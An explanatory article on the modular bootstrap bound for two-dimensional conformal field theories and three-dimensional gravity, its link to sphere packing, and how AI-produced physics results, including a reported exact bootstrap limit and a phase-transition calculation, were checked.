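The central charge $c$ roughly measures how many independent things can vibrate in a two-dimensional conformal field theory. A single free massless field has $c = 1$, and the usual model of a thin magnetic film has $c = \tfrac12$ at the temperature where the film loses its magnetism. When two theories don't affect each other, their central charges add.

If space is a circle of length $2\pi$, each state has the energy

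$$E = \Delta - \frac{c}{12},$$

where $\Delta$ is the state's scaling dimension. The vacuum has $\Delta = 0$, so its energy is negative, and every other state lies above it. The list of all the values of $\Delta$ is the spectrum.

Much of the spectrum follows from symmetry. A two-dimensional conformal theory has infinitely many symmetries (the Virasoro algebra), and applying them to one state produces a family of others at whole-number steps above it. Physicists call the lowest state in the family a primary and the rest its descendants. The vacuum's descendants start at $\Delta = 2$ in every theory, so they can't be used to tell theories apart. The interesting number is the gap, which is the $\Delta$ of the lowest primary other than the vacuum.

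On the gravity side, $c = 3L/2G$, where $L$ is the curvature radius of the space. A large $c$ therefore means a space that curves gently compared with the scale of quantum gravity. Gravity in three dimensions has no waves that travel through the interior, only ripples at the boundary, and these correspond to the vacuum's descendants. It does have black holes, which Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli found in 1992. A BTZ black hole (after their initials) without spin and with horizon radius $r$ has

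$$\Delta = \frac{c}{12}\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{L^2}\right).$$

The lightest black holes therefore have $\Delta$ near $c/12$, or $(c-1)/12$ once a small quantum correction is included. "Pure gravity" would be a theory with only the vacuum family and black holes at or above that threshold. Nobody knows whether such a theory exists. Proving that every theory has a non-vacuum primary below the threshold would rule it out.

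### Swapping the circles

The bootstrap relies mainly on the swap rule for the torus, $Z(\beta) = Z(4\pi^2/\beta)$. The rule holds because a conformal theory has no preferred length. If the space circle has length $2\pi$ and the time circle has length $\beta = \pi$, swapping them gives a space circle of length $\pi$ and a time circle of length $2\pi$. Doubling both lengths returns the space circle to $2\pi$ and makes the time circle $4\pi$, so $Z(\pi) = Z(4\pi)$.

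At the lower of the two temperatures the vacuum dominates, and its contribution depends only on $c$. At the higher one a huge number of excited states contribute, and their total has to match. John Cardy used this in 1986 to work out how many states a theory has at high energy. The logarithm of the number grows as

$$S \approx 4\pi\sqrt{\frac{cE}{12}},$$

and for a BTZ black hole this is exactly the entropy that Bekenstein and Hawking's formula gives, with the horizon's circumference in place of its area.

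Cardy's formula is about the top of the spectrum. The modular bootstrap uses the same symmetry to learn about the bottom.

### How the symmetry forces a state to exist

The swap leaves $\beta = 2\pi$ where it is. Write $\beta = 2\pi e^s$, so that the swap turns $s$ into $-s$. A graph of $Z$ against $s$ is then symmetric about $s = 0$, which means that its first derivative there is zero, and so is its third. With $x = 2\pi E$ for each state, these two conditions are

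$$\sum x\,e^{-x} = 0, \qquad \sum \left(x^3 - 3x^2 + x\right)e^{-x} = 0,$$

where the sums run over all states.

The first condition means that the average energy at $\beta = 2\pi$ is zero. Because the vacuum's energy is negative, there must be states with positive energy to balance it. But this doesn't limit how high their energies are, since either a moderate number of fairly low-energy states or a vast number of very high-energy ones could balance the vacuum.

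The second condition removes that freedom. Let $x_0 = -\pi c/6$ be the vacuum's value of $x$. Subtracting the right multiple of the first condition from the second gives

$$\sum x\,(x - x_0)\,(x + x_0 - 3)\,e^{-x} = 0.$$

The vacuum drops out of this sum, because for it the middle factor is zero. For any state with $x$ above $3 - x_0$, all three factors are positive. If every state except the vacuum were that high, the sum would consist entirely of positive terms and could not be zero. So at least one of them has $x \le 3 - x_0$, or in terms of $\Delta$,

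$$\Delta \le \frac{c}{6} + \frac{3}{2\pi} \approx \frac{c}{6} + 0.48.$$

Physicists call a combination of conditions like this one a functional. It turns a proposed spectrum into a number that has to be zero. It takes skill to choose a functional that can't give zero unless the spectrum includes a low state.

This inequality is useless for large $c$ because the vacuum's descendant at $\Delta = 2$ already satisfies it. Simeon Hellerman's 2009 proof divides out the descendants before taking derivatives, so the state whose existence it proves must be a new primary. The rest of the argument is similar, and the constant changes only from 0.48 to 0.47.

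*Universal Bounds on Operator Dimensions in General 2D Conformal Field Theories* (2015) sets out two conditions for the proof. The theory must be unitary (no negative probabilities) and have no chiral primaries, which are states made only of left-moving or only of right-moving waves and are a sign of additional symmetry. The vacuum's own descendants don't count as chiral primaries.

Some papers write Hellerman's bound as $c_{\rm tot}/12$ plus a constant, where $c_{\rm tot}$ is the sum of the central charges of the left-moving and right-moving waves. Each of those is $c$ here, so the leading term is $c/6$, twice the black hole threshold of $c/12$. Qualls and Shapere (2013) use this notation in *Bounds on Operator Dimensions in 2D Conformal Field Theories*. They extended the proof to the second and third primaries above the vacuum and found bounds with the same leading term. A theory that meets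 the conditions therefore can't have just one isolated low primary.

### Why the bound stayed at $c/6$

In gravity, $c/6$ is a natural limit for this argument to reach. In three dimensions, the Hawking-Page transition happens at $\beta = 2\pi$, the temperature that the swap leaves unchanged. The black hole that forms there has $r = L$ and therefore $\Delta = c/6$. *Parity and the modular bootstrap* (2018) describes Hellerman's bound as the dimension of the lightest BTZ black hole that dominates at some temperature.

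Lighter black holes also exist, down to $c/12$. They are stable, unlike the small black holes in five-dimensional AdS, because in three dimensions a black hole's temperature is proportional to its radius. But at the temperature of one of these lighter black holes, the hot gas has the lower free energy, so the black hole contributes very little to the partition function. A few derivatives at $\beta = 2\pi$ depend mostly on the states that dominate just above and just below the transition, and very little on the black holes between $c/12$ and $c/6$.

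The obvious next step was to add more derivatives. *Universal Bounds on Operator Dimensions in General 2D Conformal Field Theories* reports that this lowers the bound considerably at finite $c$, but that for large $c$ the improved bounds seem to approach the same value as before. With any fixed number of derivatives, the improvement becomes negligible when $c$ is large enough. To get a lower slope, one has to increase the number of derivatives along with $c$, or find a functional that doesn't rely on derivatives at one temperature.

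### The link to sphere packing

The second route came from the old geometrical problem of how densely equal balls can fill space. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli showed in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) that the best known method for proving upper limits on this density is closely related to the modular bootstrap.

The connection is easiest to follow in a theory of $c$ free fields whose values wrap around, like the angle on a clock face. Such a theory has more symmetry, $U(1)^c$, and therefore larger families and fewer primaries. The primaries correspond to the points of a lattice in $2c$ dimensions, with one point per unit of volume, and a primary's $\Delta$ is half the squared distance of its point from the origin. The vacuum is the origin itself. If $P(\beta)$ is the sum of $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ over the primaries, the swap rule becomes

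$$P\!\left(\frac{4\pi^2}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{c} P(\beta).$$

For $c = 4$ there is a theory whose lattice is $E_8$, the most symmetrical one in eight dimensions. It has 240 primaries with $\Delta = 1$, 2,160 with $\Delta = 2$, 6,720 with $\Delta = 3$, and so on. At $\beta = 4\pi$ almost everything except the vacuum is negligible, and $P = 1.00084$. At $\beta = \pi$ the excited states matter a great deal:

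$$P(\pi) = 1 + 10.371 + 4.034 + 0.542 + 0.061 + \dots = 16.013.$$

This matches the rule, which requires $2^4 \times 1.00084 = 16.013$. If the lattice had 239 points at the shortest distance instead of 240, with everything else unchanged, the two sides would not agree.

A lattice becomes a packing when equal balls centered on its points grow until they touch. A larger gap means the nearest points are farther apart, so the balls are bigger and the packing is denser. For $E_8$ the gap is 1, the nearest points are $\sqrt2$ apart, and the balls fill 25.4% of the space. An upper limit on the gap is therefore also an upper limit on the density.

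In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to prove such limits with a well-chosen function $f$ of the distance from the origin. For a lattice like $E_8$, the sum of $f$ over all points equals the sum of its Fourier transform $\hat f$, so if $\hat f = -f$, both sums must be zero. As in Hellerman's proof, if $f$ is also never negative at the origin or beyond some distance $R$, and not zero everywhere there, at least one point other than the origin must lie closer than $R$. Hartman and colleagues identify the usual modular bootstrap with the part of Cohn and Elkies's method that uses functions with $\hat f = -f$. This relates the two methods of proof, but doesn't provide a conformal field theory for every packing.

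In most dimensions nobody knows the best $f$, but Maryna Viazovska found it for eight dimensions in 2016 and soon afterwards, with four colleagues, for 24. This proved that $E_8$ and the Leech lattice are the densest packings in those dimensions. The Leech lattice's nearest points are 2 apart, which translates into a gap of 2 at $c = 12$. Hartman and colleagues show that this is exactly the bootstrap's bound for $U(1)^c$ theories at that central charge. They also found that the functionals for $c = 4$ and $c = 12$, which correspond to Viazovska's functions, are essentially ones physicists already had from a different bootstrap problem, about the correlations between four points on a line.

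### From $c/8.5$ to $c/9.1$

Ordinary gravity in three dimensions has only the Virasoro symmetry that every two-dimensional conformal theory has, not the $U(1)^c$ symmetry. The swap rule for primaries then looks like the one above with an exponent of 1 instead of $c$, if one measures energies from the black hole threshold. This corresponds to a two-dimensional packing problem, however large $c$ is. The central charge enters the problem only through the vacuum, whose squared distance from the origin is now negative, $-(c-1)/6$. No real packing has such a point, but the same kind of functional still works.

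Hartman and colleagues used functionals adapted to this case to prove that for large $c$ the gap is at most about $c/8.503$. This was the first proof of a slope below Hellerman's $\tfrac16$. They noted that their functional was not the best possible.

In the same year, Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Amirhossein Tajdini searched for the best functional by computer. Earlier numerical work had worked well only up to a central charge of about 100, where the ratio of the bound to $c$ was still changing. With a faster algorithm, they reached about 1,800, where the ratio had almost settled, and estimated by extrapolation that its limit is $1/9.1$. This value is likely but not proven.

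The table compares the bounds for a theory with $c = 1{,}200$, whose space has a curvature radius of $800\,G$. The last column gives the horizon radius of a BTZ black hole with the same $\Delta$.

| Bound | Formula | Gap at $c = 1{,}200$ | Horizon radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerman | $c/6 + 0.47$ | 200.5 | 1.00 $L$ |
| Hartman and colleagues | $c/8.503$ | 141.1 | 0.64 $L$ |
| Numerical estimate | $c/9.1$ | 131.9 | 0.56 $L$ |
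| Black hole threshold | $(c-1)/12$ | 99.9 | 0 |

Hellerman's proof guarantees that the theory contains either a particle or a black hole no larger than about $L$. The 2019 proof lowers this limit to $0.64\,L$, and the numerical estimate lowers it to $0.56\,L$. In $\Delta$, the numerical bound is about two thirds of the way from Hellerman's bound to the threshold. A pure gravity theory easily satisfies all three bounds, because its first black holes are at $\Delta = 99.9$.

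### What an exact limit settles

A better functional might always lower the bound a little further. To show that the bound is exact, one needs to find a spectrum that meets every condition of the test and has a gap equal to the bound. No functional can exclude such a spectrum, so none can give a lower bound. The spectrum need not belong to a real theory. It only has to satisfy the conditions in this version of the test, which are the swap rule and the requirement that no energy level contains a negative number of states.

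One such spectrum is easy to construct, and it shows how far the spinless test could ever go. Take the vacuum and add whatever the swap turns it into. The result obeys the swap rule automatically, because a second swap just exchanges the two parts. With $a = (c-1)/12$, and with energies measured from the threshold, the vacuum contributes $e^{a\beta}$, apart from a small correction. Its partner is

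$$\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\,e^{4\pi^2 a/\beta} = \int_0^\infty 2\pi\, I_0\!\left(4\pi\sqrt{aE}\right) e^{-\beta E}\,dE.$$

The right-hand side is a sum over states with energies from zero upwards, and the Bessel function $I_0$, which gives their density, is never negative. The density grows like $e^{4\pi\sqrt{aE}}$, as the black hole entropy formula predicts. So this spectrum has a vacuum, black holes from exactly $(c-1)/12$ upwards, and nothing in between. It looks like pure gravity and satisfies the spinless test. But it isn't a proper theory, because its states form a continuous range, and a quantum system of finite size has separate energy levels with whole numbers of states.

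The spinless bound therefore can't drop below $(c-1)/12$, so this version of the bootstrap can't rule out pure gravity, whatever exact value Claude found. It can only exclude theories with larger gaps, in which the first new state comes well above the lightest possible black hole.

If the numerical estimate is close to the truth, the exact limit also lies well above the threshold. For $c = 1{,}200$, some spectra with nothing new below about 132 would then still pass the test, although black holes should be possible from 100 upwards. A better functional or a larger computer couldn't exclude these spectra, so physicists would have to add conditions. That would be the most practical consequence of Claude's result, because people have been trying to improve the spinless bound since 2009. An exact value would also replace the proved bound of $c/8.503$, lowering the guaranteed ceiling by about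 nine units at $c = 1{,}200$.

"Simplest version" could also refer to the spinless bootstrap for $U(1)^c$ theories, which is mathematically cleaner because its vacuum sits at the origin. The best proved slope there is about $1/9.80$, which follows from a 1978 bound on sphere packings by Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein. Extrapolated numerical bounds suggest $1/\pi^2$, or about $1/9.87$. An exact limit for this version would interest mathematicians more, since it would help show how strong Cohn and Elkies's method is in very high dimensions. It would be less relevant to ordinary gravity, which lacks the extra symmetry. Anthropic describes the technique as a test for theories of quantum gravity, which fits the Virasoro version somewhat better. The preprint is on Hexagon, a repository for research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science.

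### Adding spin

The most obvious condition to add is that spin, the momentum $J$ of a state around the circle, has to be a whole number. Cutting the torus open, turning one end through a full circle and gluing it back therefore leaves the partition function unchanged. Combining such turns with the swap produces infinitely many further symmetries, and a real theory has to satisfy all of them.

The spectrum made of the vacuum and its partner fails this stricter test. In 2007, Alexander Maloney and Edward Witten tried to repair it by applying every combination of turns and swaps to the vacuum and adding up the results. On the gravity side, this amounts to summing over all smooth shapes of spacetime that fit inside the torus. The sum obeys every symmetry, but its spectrum is still continuous, and later work showed that it contains a negative number of states at some energies, which is impossible.

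The negative numbers are worst for states with large spin. In 2019 physicists found that one extra primary could cancel them if its twist, $\Delta - |J|$, were no more than $(c-1)/16$. In pure gravity every primary except the vacuum has a twist of at least $(c-1)/12$. For $c = 1{,}200$ that minimum is 99.9, but the extra primary would need a twist of 74.9 or less. This suggests that pure gravity doesn't exist, at least as a single ordinary quantum theory.

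*Finite Gauss–Sum Modular Kernels* (2025) goes further and states as a theorem that no theory with only Virasoro symmetry can have a gap above $(c-1)/12$. The argument also uses functionals, but applies them to a combination of the swap and a turn. A positive surplus among the states with odd spin then forces one of them to lie below the threshold. If the proof is right, it lowers the bound from about $c/9.1$ to $c/12$ in one step and also rules out pure gravity. That is a lot for one argument to prove, and it goes against earlier numerical calculations, in which the condition that spins are whole numbers made less and less difference to the bound on $\Delta$ as $c$ grew. Those calculations used a limited number of derivatives, though, so they may have missed an effect that only appears with many more.

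Other physicists use AI to try to build a spectrum, or list of states, that satisfies the conditions, and see where they fail. Thaler (2026), in *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap*, describes searches of this kind for theories with a small central charge and a large gap, in which machine learning revealed an apparent obstruction. The obstruction may not be real, because an optimiser can miss a solution that exists, whereas a functional excludes every spectrum above its bound at once. Thaler's slides list exactness guarantees, calibrated statistics and explicit checks with symbolic software as possible ways to back up such findings. The searches don't test the large-$c$ bounds in the table, because they concern small $c$, where the dual space is too strongly curved for general relativity to apply.

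## How did Claude do the work, and how was it checked?

Copies of Claude, organised as a small research group, did almost all of the phase-transition calculation. A physicist checked several cases with known answers, and Claude then got the same result by a different method. Less is on record about checks of the modular bootstrap limit, though other people can check that kind of result more easily.

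### Who did what

People posed both problems. Five physicists set out the phase-transition calculation in 2003, and researchers have sought a better bootstrap bound since Hellerman's 2009 proof. Neither EconoTimes nor Reed mentions who chose these two problems, how long the work took, or what prompts and software it involved.

The section "A note about Claude's methods" comes before the two results in Anthropic's post, so it presumably applies to both. Reed, who summarised the post two days later, writes that Fable 5.2 ran "a small research group of copies of itself". The copies worked out almost every piece of the phase-transition calculation independently and compared their mathematics with known results. Such copies are separate runs of one model, each with its own task and working notes. They can work in parallel and check each other's results, but they had the same training, so they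 are likely to share blind spots.

An earlier project gives some idea of how such a group can divide its work. In August 2026, Claude found a result about the Riemann zeta function as a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, 60 subagents took part. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and 13 served as validators. Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts from people. The black hole group, which Reed calls small, may have worked quite differently.

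The heading of the black hole post begins "Claude solves", while the title Anthropic set for browser tabs and link previews begins "Claude Fable 5.2 solves". Both refer to the same two results.

### Two calculations, one number

The preprint on the phase transition reports $b = -1.48 \times 10^{-3}\,\lambda^2$, according to EconoTimes. Only the sign matters for the physics, but the digits are very useful for checking, because two unrelated wrong calculations would agree on the sign about half the time but hardly ever on three digits.

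That makes the second Claude calculation good evidence, as long as any errors in it would differ from those in the first. For example, one method could add up vibration patterns on the sphere while the other integrates over the positions where particles interact. A slip in one would then be unlikely to reappear in the other. But both calculations could start from the same misread convention or leave out the same diagram.

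Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose one problem in twenty is set up in a way that misleads every attempt, and each attempt also has a 20% chance of a separate random slip. Out of 1,000 pairs of attempts, 640 contain no slips and therefore agree. In 32 of those, the set-up misled both attempts, so the agreed number is wrong. A single calculation would be wrong 24% of the time, while a number that two calculations agree on would be wrong 5% of the time, always because of a shared mistake.

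A repeat by people, or by another company's model, would reduce that risk more than another run of Claude, though another run would be cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a rerun that produced ten million tokens would cost $400 for the output.

### Known cases

Testing against known cases can catch shared mistakes, because the right answer comes from somebody else's work. The checker changes the problem into one that physicists have already solved and sees whether the same method gives their answer. EconoTimes doesn't list the cases that the physicist checked, but some candidates are obvious.

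| Known case | Required answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions | Hagedorn temperature of $0.380/R$ | The count of particle states |
| First correction in $\lambda$ | Hagedorn temperature higher by a fraction $\lambda/8\pi^2$ | Two-loop diagrams |
| Gluons only | The negative $b$ of pure Yang-Mills theory | Three-loop diagrams without fermions or scalars |
| Supersymmetric weighting | No dependence on $\lambda$ | Cancellations between all the particle types |

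In 2004, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich found the correction in the second row. They counted the necklaces again, including the small energy shifts that interactions cause, without using Feynman diagrams on a sphere. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the correction raises the Hagedorn temperature by about 0.13%. A calculation that doesn't reproduce this number has an error at two loops, so its three-loop answer couldn't be trusted.

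The gluon-only case reaches three loops, where most of the difficulty lies, but it doesn't test the diagrams with fermions and scalars. The last row is the best test of those. If you count fermionic states with a minus sign and weight the particles' charges and spins suitably, supersymmetry makes the states cancel in pairs, and what is left can't depend on the coupling. Every correction therefore has to vanish, and one diagram with a wrong sign or factor would normally spoil the cancellation.

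### Checking a limit

The bootstrap result needs different checks. A functional must prove the bound, and a spectrum that reaches the bound shows it is exact. Other people can check both without knowing how Claude found them. For theories with $U(1)^c$ symmetry at $c = 4$, Viazovska's function proves the bound and the $E_8$ lattice reaches it, so the bound is known to be exact.

Checking a functional requires showing that it isn't negative at any energy above the bound. There are infinitely many such energies, so testing many values on a computer isn't enough. For example, the function $(x - 1.0005)^2 - 10^{-7}$ is positive at every multiple of 0.001 but negative in a tiny interval around 1.0005. A proof has to rule out such dips, either by algebra or by computer arithmetic that keeps strict limits on its rounding errors.

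An explicit spectrum also protects against trusting a numerical trend. *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (2026) has an example, for theories with a central charge barely above 1. As the functionals include more derivatives, the bound falls for a while roughly in inverse proportion to the number of derivatives. Extending lines through the results for five values of $c$ to infinitely many derivatives would put three of the five bounds below zero. That is impossible because no bound from this method can fall below $(c-1)/12$, so the trend has to flatten.

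The proof that it must flatten uses a real theory with $c = 1$, a free field whose values wrap around a circle. Adding $(c-1)/12$ to the dimension of every state in that theory gives a new list of states. The list has no vacuum, but it satisfies the swap rule for the larger $c$, so any functional must give zero when applied to it. A functional that proved a bound below $(c-1)/12$ would be non-negative on every state in the list. The total could then be zero only if the functional were zero on all of them, and that can't hold for every size of the circle. At $c = 1.003$, no amount of computing can therefore bring the bound below 0.00025.

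A check of Claude's limit would also compare it with older bounds, because an exact limit can't lie above a proved bound for the same version of the bootstrap. This comparison is difficult because the available figures appear to conflict. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* gives the best proved bound for ordinary theories as about $c/9.797$, stronger than the 2019 bound of $c/8.503$. At $c = 1{,}200$, it would limit the gap to 122.5. But the best possible spinless bound is numerically estimated at $c/9.1$, or 131.9, and no spinless proof should be able to beat that. Either the proof uses more than the spinless conditions, or the extrapolated estimate is off, or the $c/9.797$ figure belongs to theories with $U(1)^c$ symmetry. The last seems most likely, since sphere packing gives a figure for those theories that agrees with it to three digits.

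The limit is a mathematical statement, so someone could also write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checks that EconoTimes and Reed describe all concern the phase transition. Both preprints are on Hexagon, which screens deposits but leaves readers to judge whether they are correct. Their Hexagon numbers are consecutive, so Anthropic probably submitted them together, around 7 November.

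### What physicists have said

As of early December 2026, no physicist outside the project seems to have published an assessment of either result. In an essay of 26 November, Oppenheim asks whether AI has come for quantum gravity, but discusses the paper written with GPT-6 Astra and doesn't mention Claude's two results.

Oppenheim expects more false alarms in physics because it has nothing like Lean, which mathematicians can use to check a proof. He suggests three quick tests for a proposed theory of quantum gravity. It should get the black hole entropy right by counting microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit.

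He also had a group of Claude agents referee the paper. They listed 21 known obstacles to its approach and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't address the other seven. Oppenheim didn't check every detail, but he knows the subject well enough to be confident of the overall verdict.

His three tests don't apply to Claude's results, because Claude didn't propose a theory. The bootstrap limit is mathematics, which Lean can check. The phase-transition calculation is closer to what worries him, because nobody has a routine way to express a three-loop calculation on a sphere in Lean. Physicists have to rely on comparing it with known cases and repeating the calculation.

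### The jamming problem

In an earlier case, the work was divided differently. Lee (2026), in *Claude’s Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is ‘Essentially Correct,’ Physicists Say*, describes how Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi of La Sapienza University in Rome used Claude on a problem about jamming, which happens when grains or balls are packed more and more densely until they suddenly become rigid while staying disordered. In 2014 the two physicists and their collaborators worked out a theory of jamming. Two of its parameters, about 0.292 and 0.708, always added up to one. Numerical calculations left little doubt about the sum, but nobody could explain it. Dumé (2026), in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, writes that they had been unable to solve the problem for ten years.

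Parisi and Zamponi first had Claude reproduce the numerical results and then asked for a proof. The approach was sound, but the proof contained errors and took several rounds of checking and revision. They completed the proof and published the paper on 1 July 2026. Zamponi said that "the answer was right there". The two had been looking for something deeper and had overlooked a simpler case.

Claude could be useful there despite its errors because everyone already knew what the proof had to show. If a step failed, Parisi and Zamponi could repair it and keep the idea. A wrong step in the black hole calculation would have done more damage, because nobody knew the sign of $b$ beforehand and a single wrong factor could have reversed it without a visible trace. The physicist's known cases provide part of the check that the numerical results provided for jamming.

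### Deriving an answer and proposing a model

In both black hole problems, the theory or the rules were fixed and Claude had to work out their consequences. In a March 2026 guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz argued that AI is better suited to problems whose "conceptual framework is established and the goal well-defined" than to paradigm-shifting ones. He tested this by supervising Claude through a research calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student.

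By September, Claude was doing much harder calculations. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his former field, which Claude did a month later. It computed a nine-loop scattering amplitude, which describes how particles collide, in $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills, very likely the same theory as in the phase-transition result. Loop count alone doesn't show how much harder this was than the three-loop calculation here, because an amplitude in flat space benefits from symmetries that heat and the sphere spoil. Von Hippel chose a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle. He argues that the difficulty of a computation is easier to judge in advance than the difficulty of finding a new idea.

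ModelSMC, the Tübingen group's algorithm, has Claude propose the theory itself, then uses data to weight each proposal. This differs from deriving a result from a given theory. In the cup of tea example, the formula for the temperature follows from the cooling law, and anyone can check it without a thermometer by substituting it back into that law. The derivation stays correct even if real tea also cools by evaporation, but only measurements can show whether the theory should include evaporation.

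Evidence therefore builds up differently for a derivation and for a model fitted to data. Once someone has verified a derivation, new data can't overturn it, though they may show that the theory doesn't describe the world. $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills doesn't describe the world, but the sign of $b$ is still definite. A model that fits existing recordings may fail on new ones, and a model that nobody has written yet may fit better. More computing helps to confirm $b$, but it can't replace a missing experiment on a nerve cell.

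Claude had almost certainly read about the M-type current before ModelSMC arrived at it, so it was hard to tell discovery from recall. In the phase-transition problem, by contrast, the published work stopped short of the answer. Claude could use everything it had read about loops and spheres, but it still had to calculate $b$.
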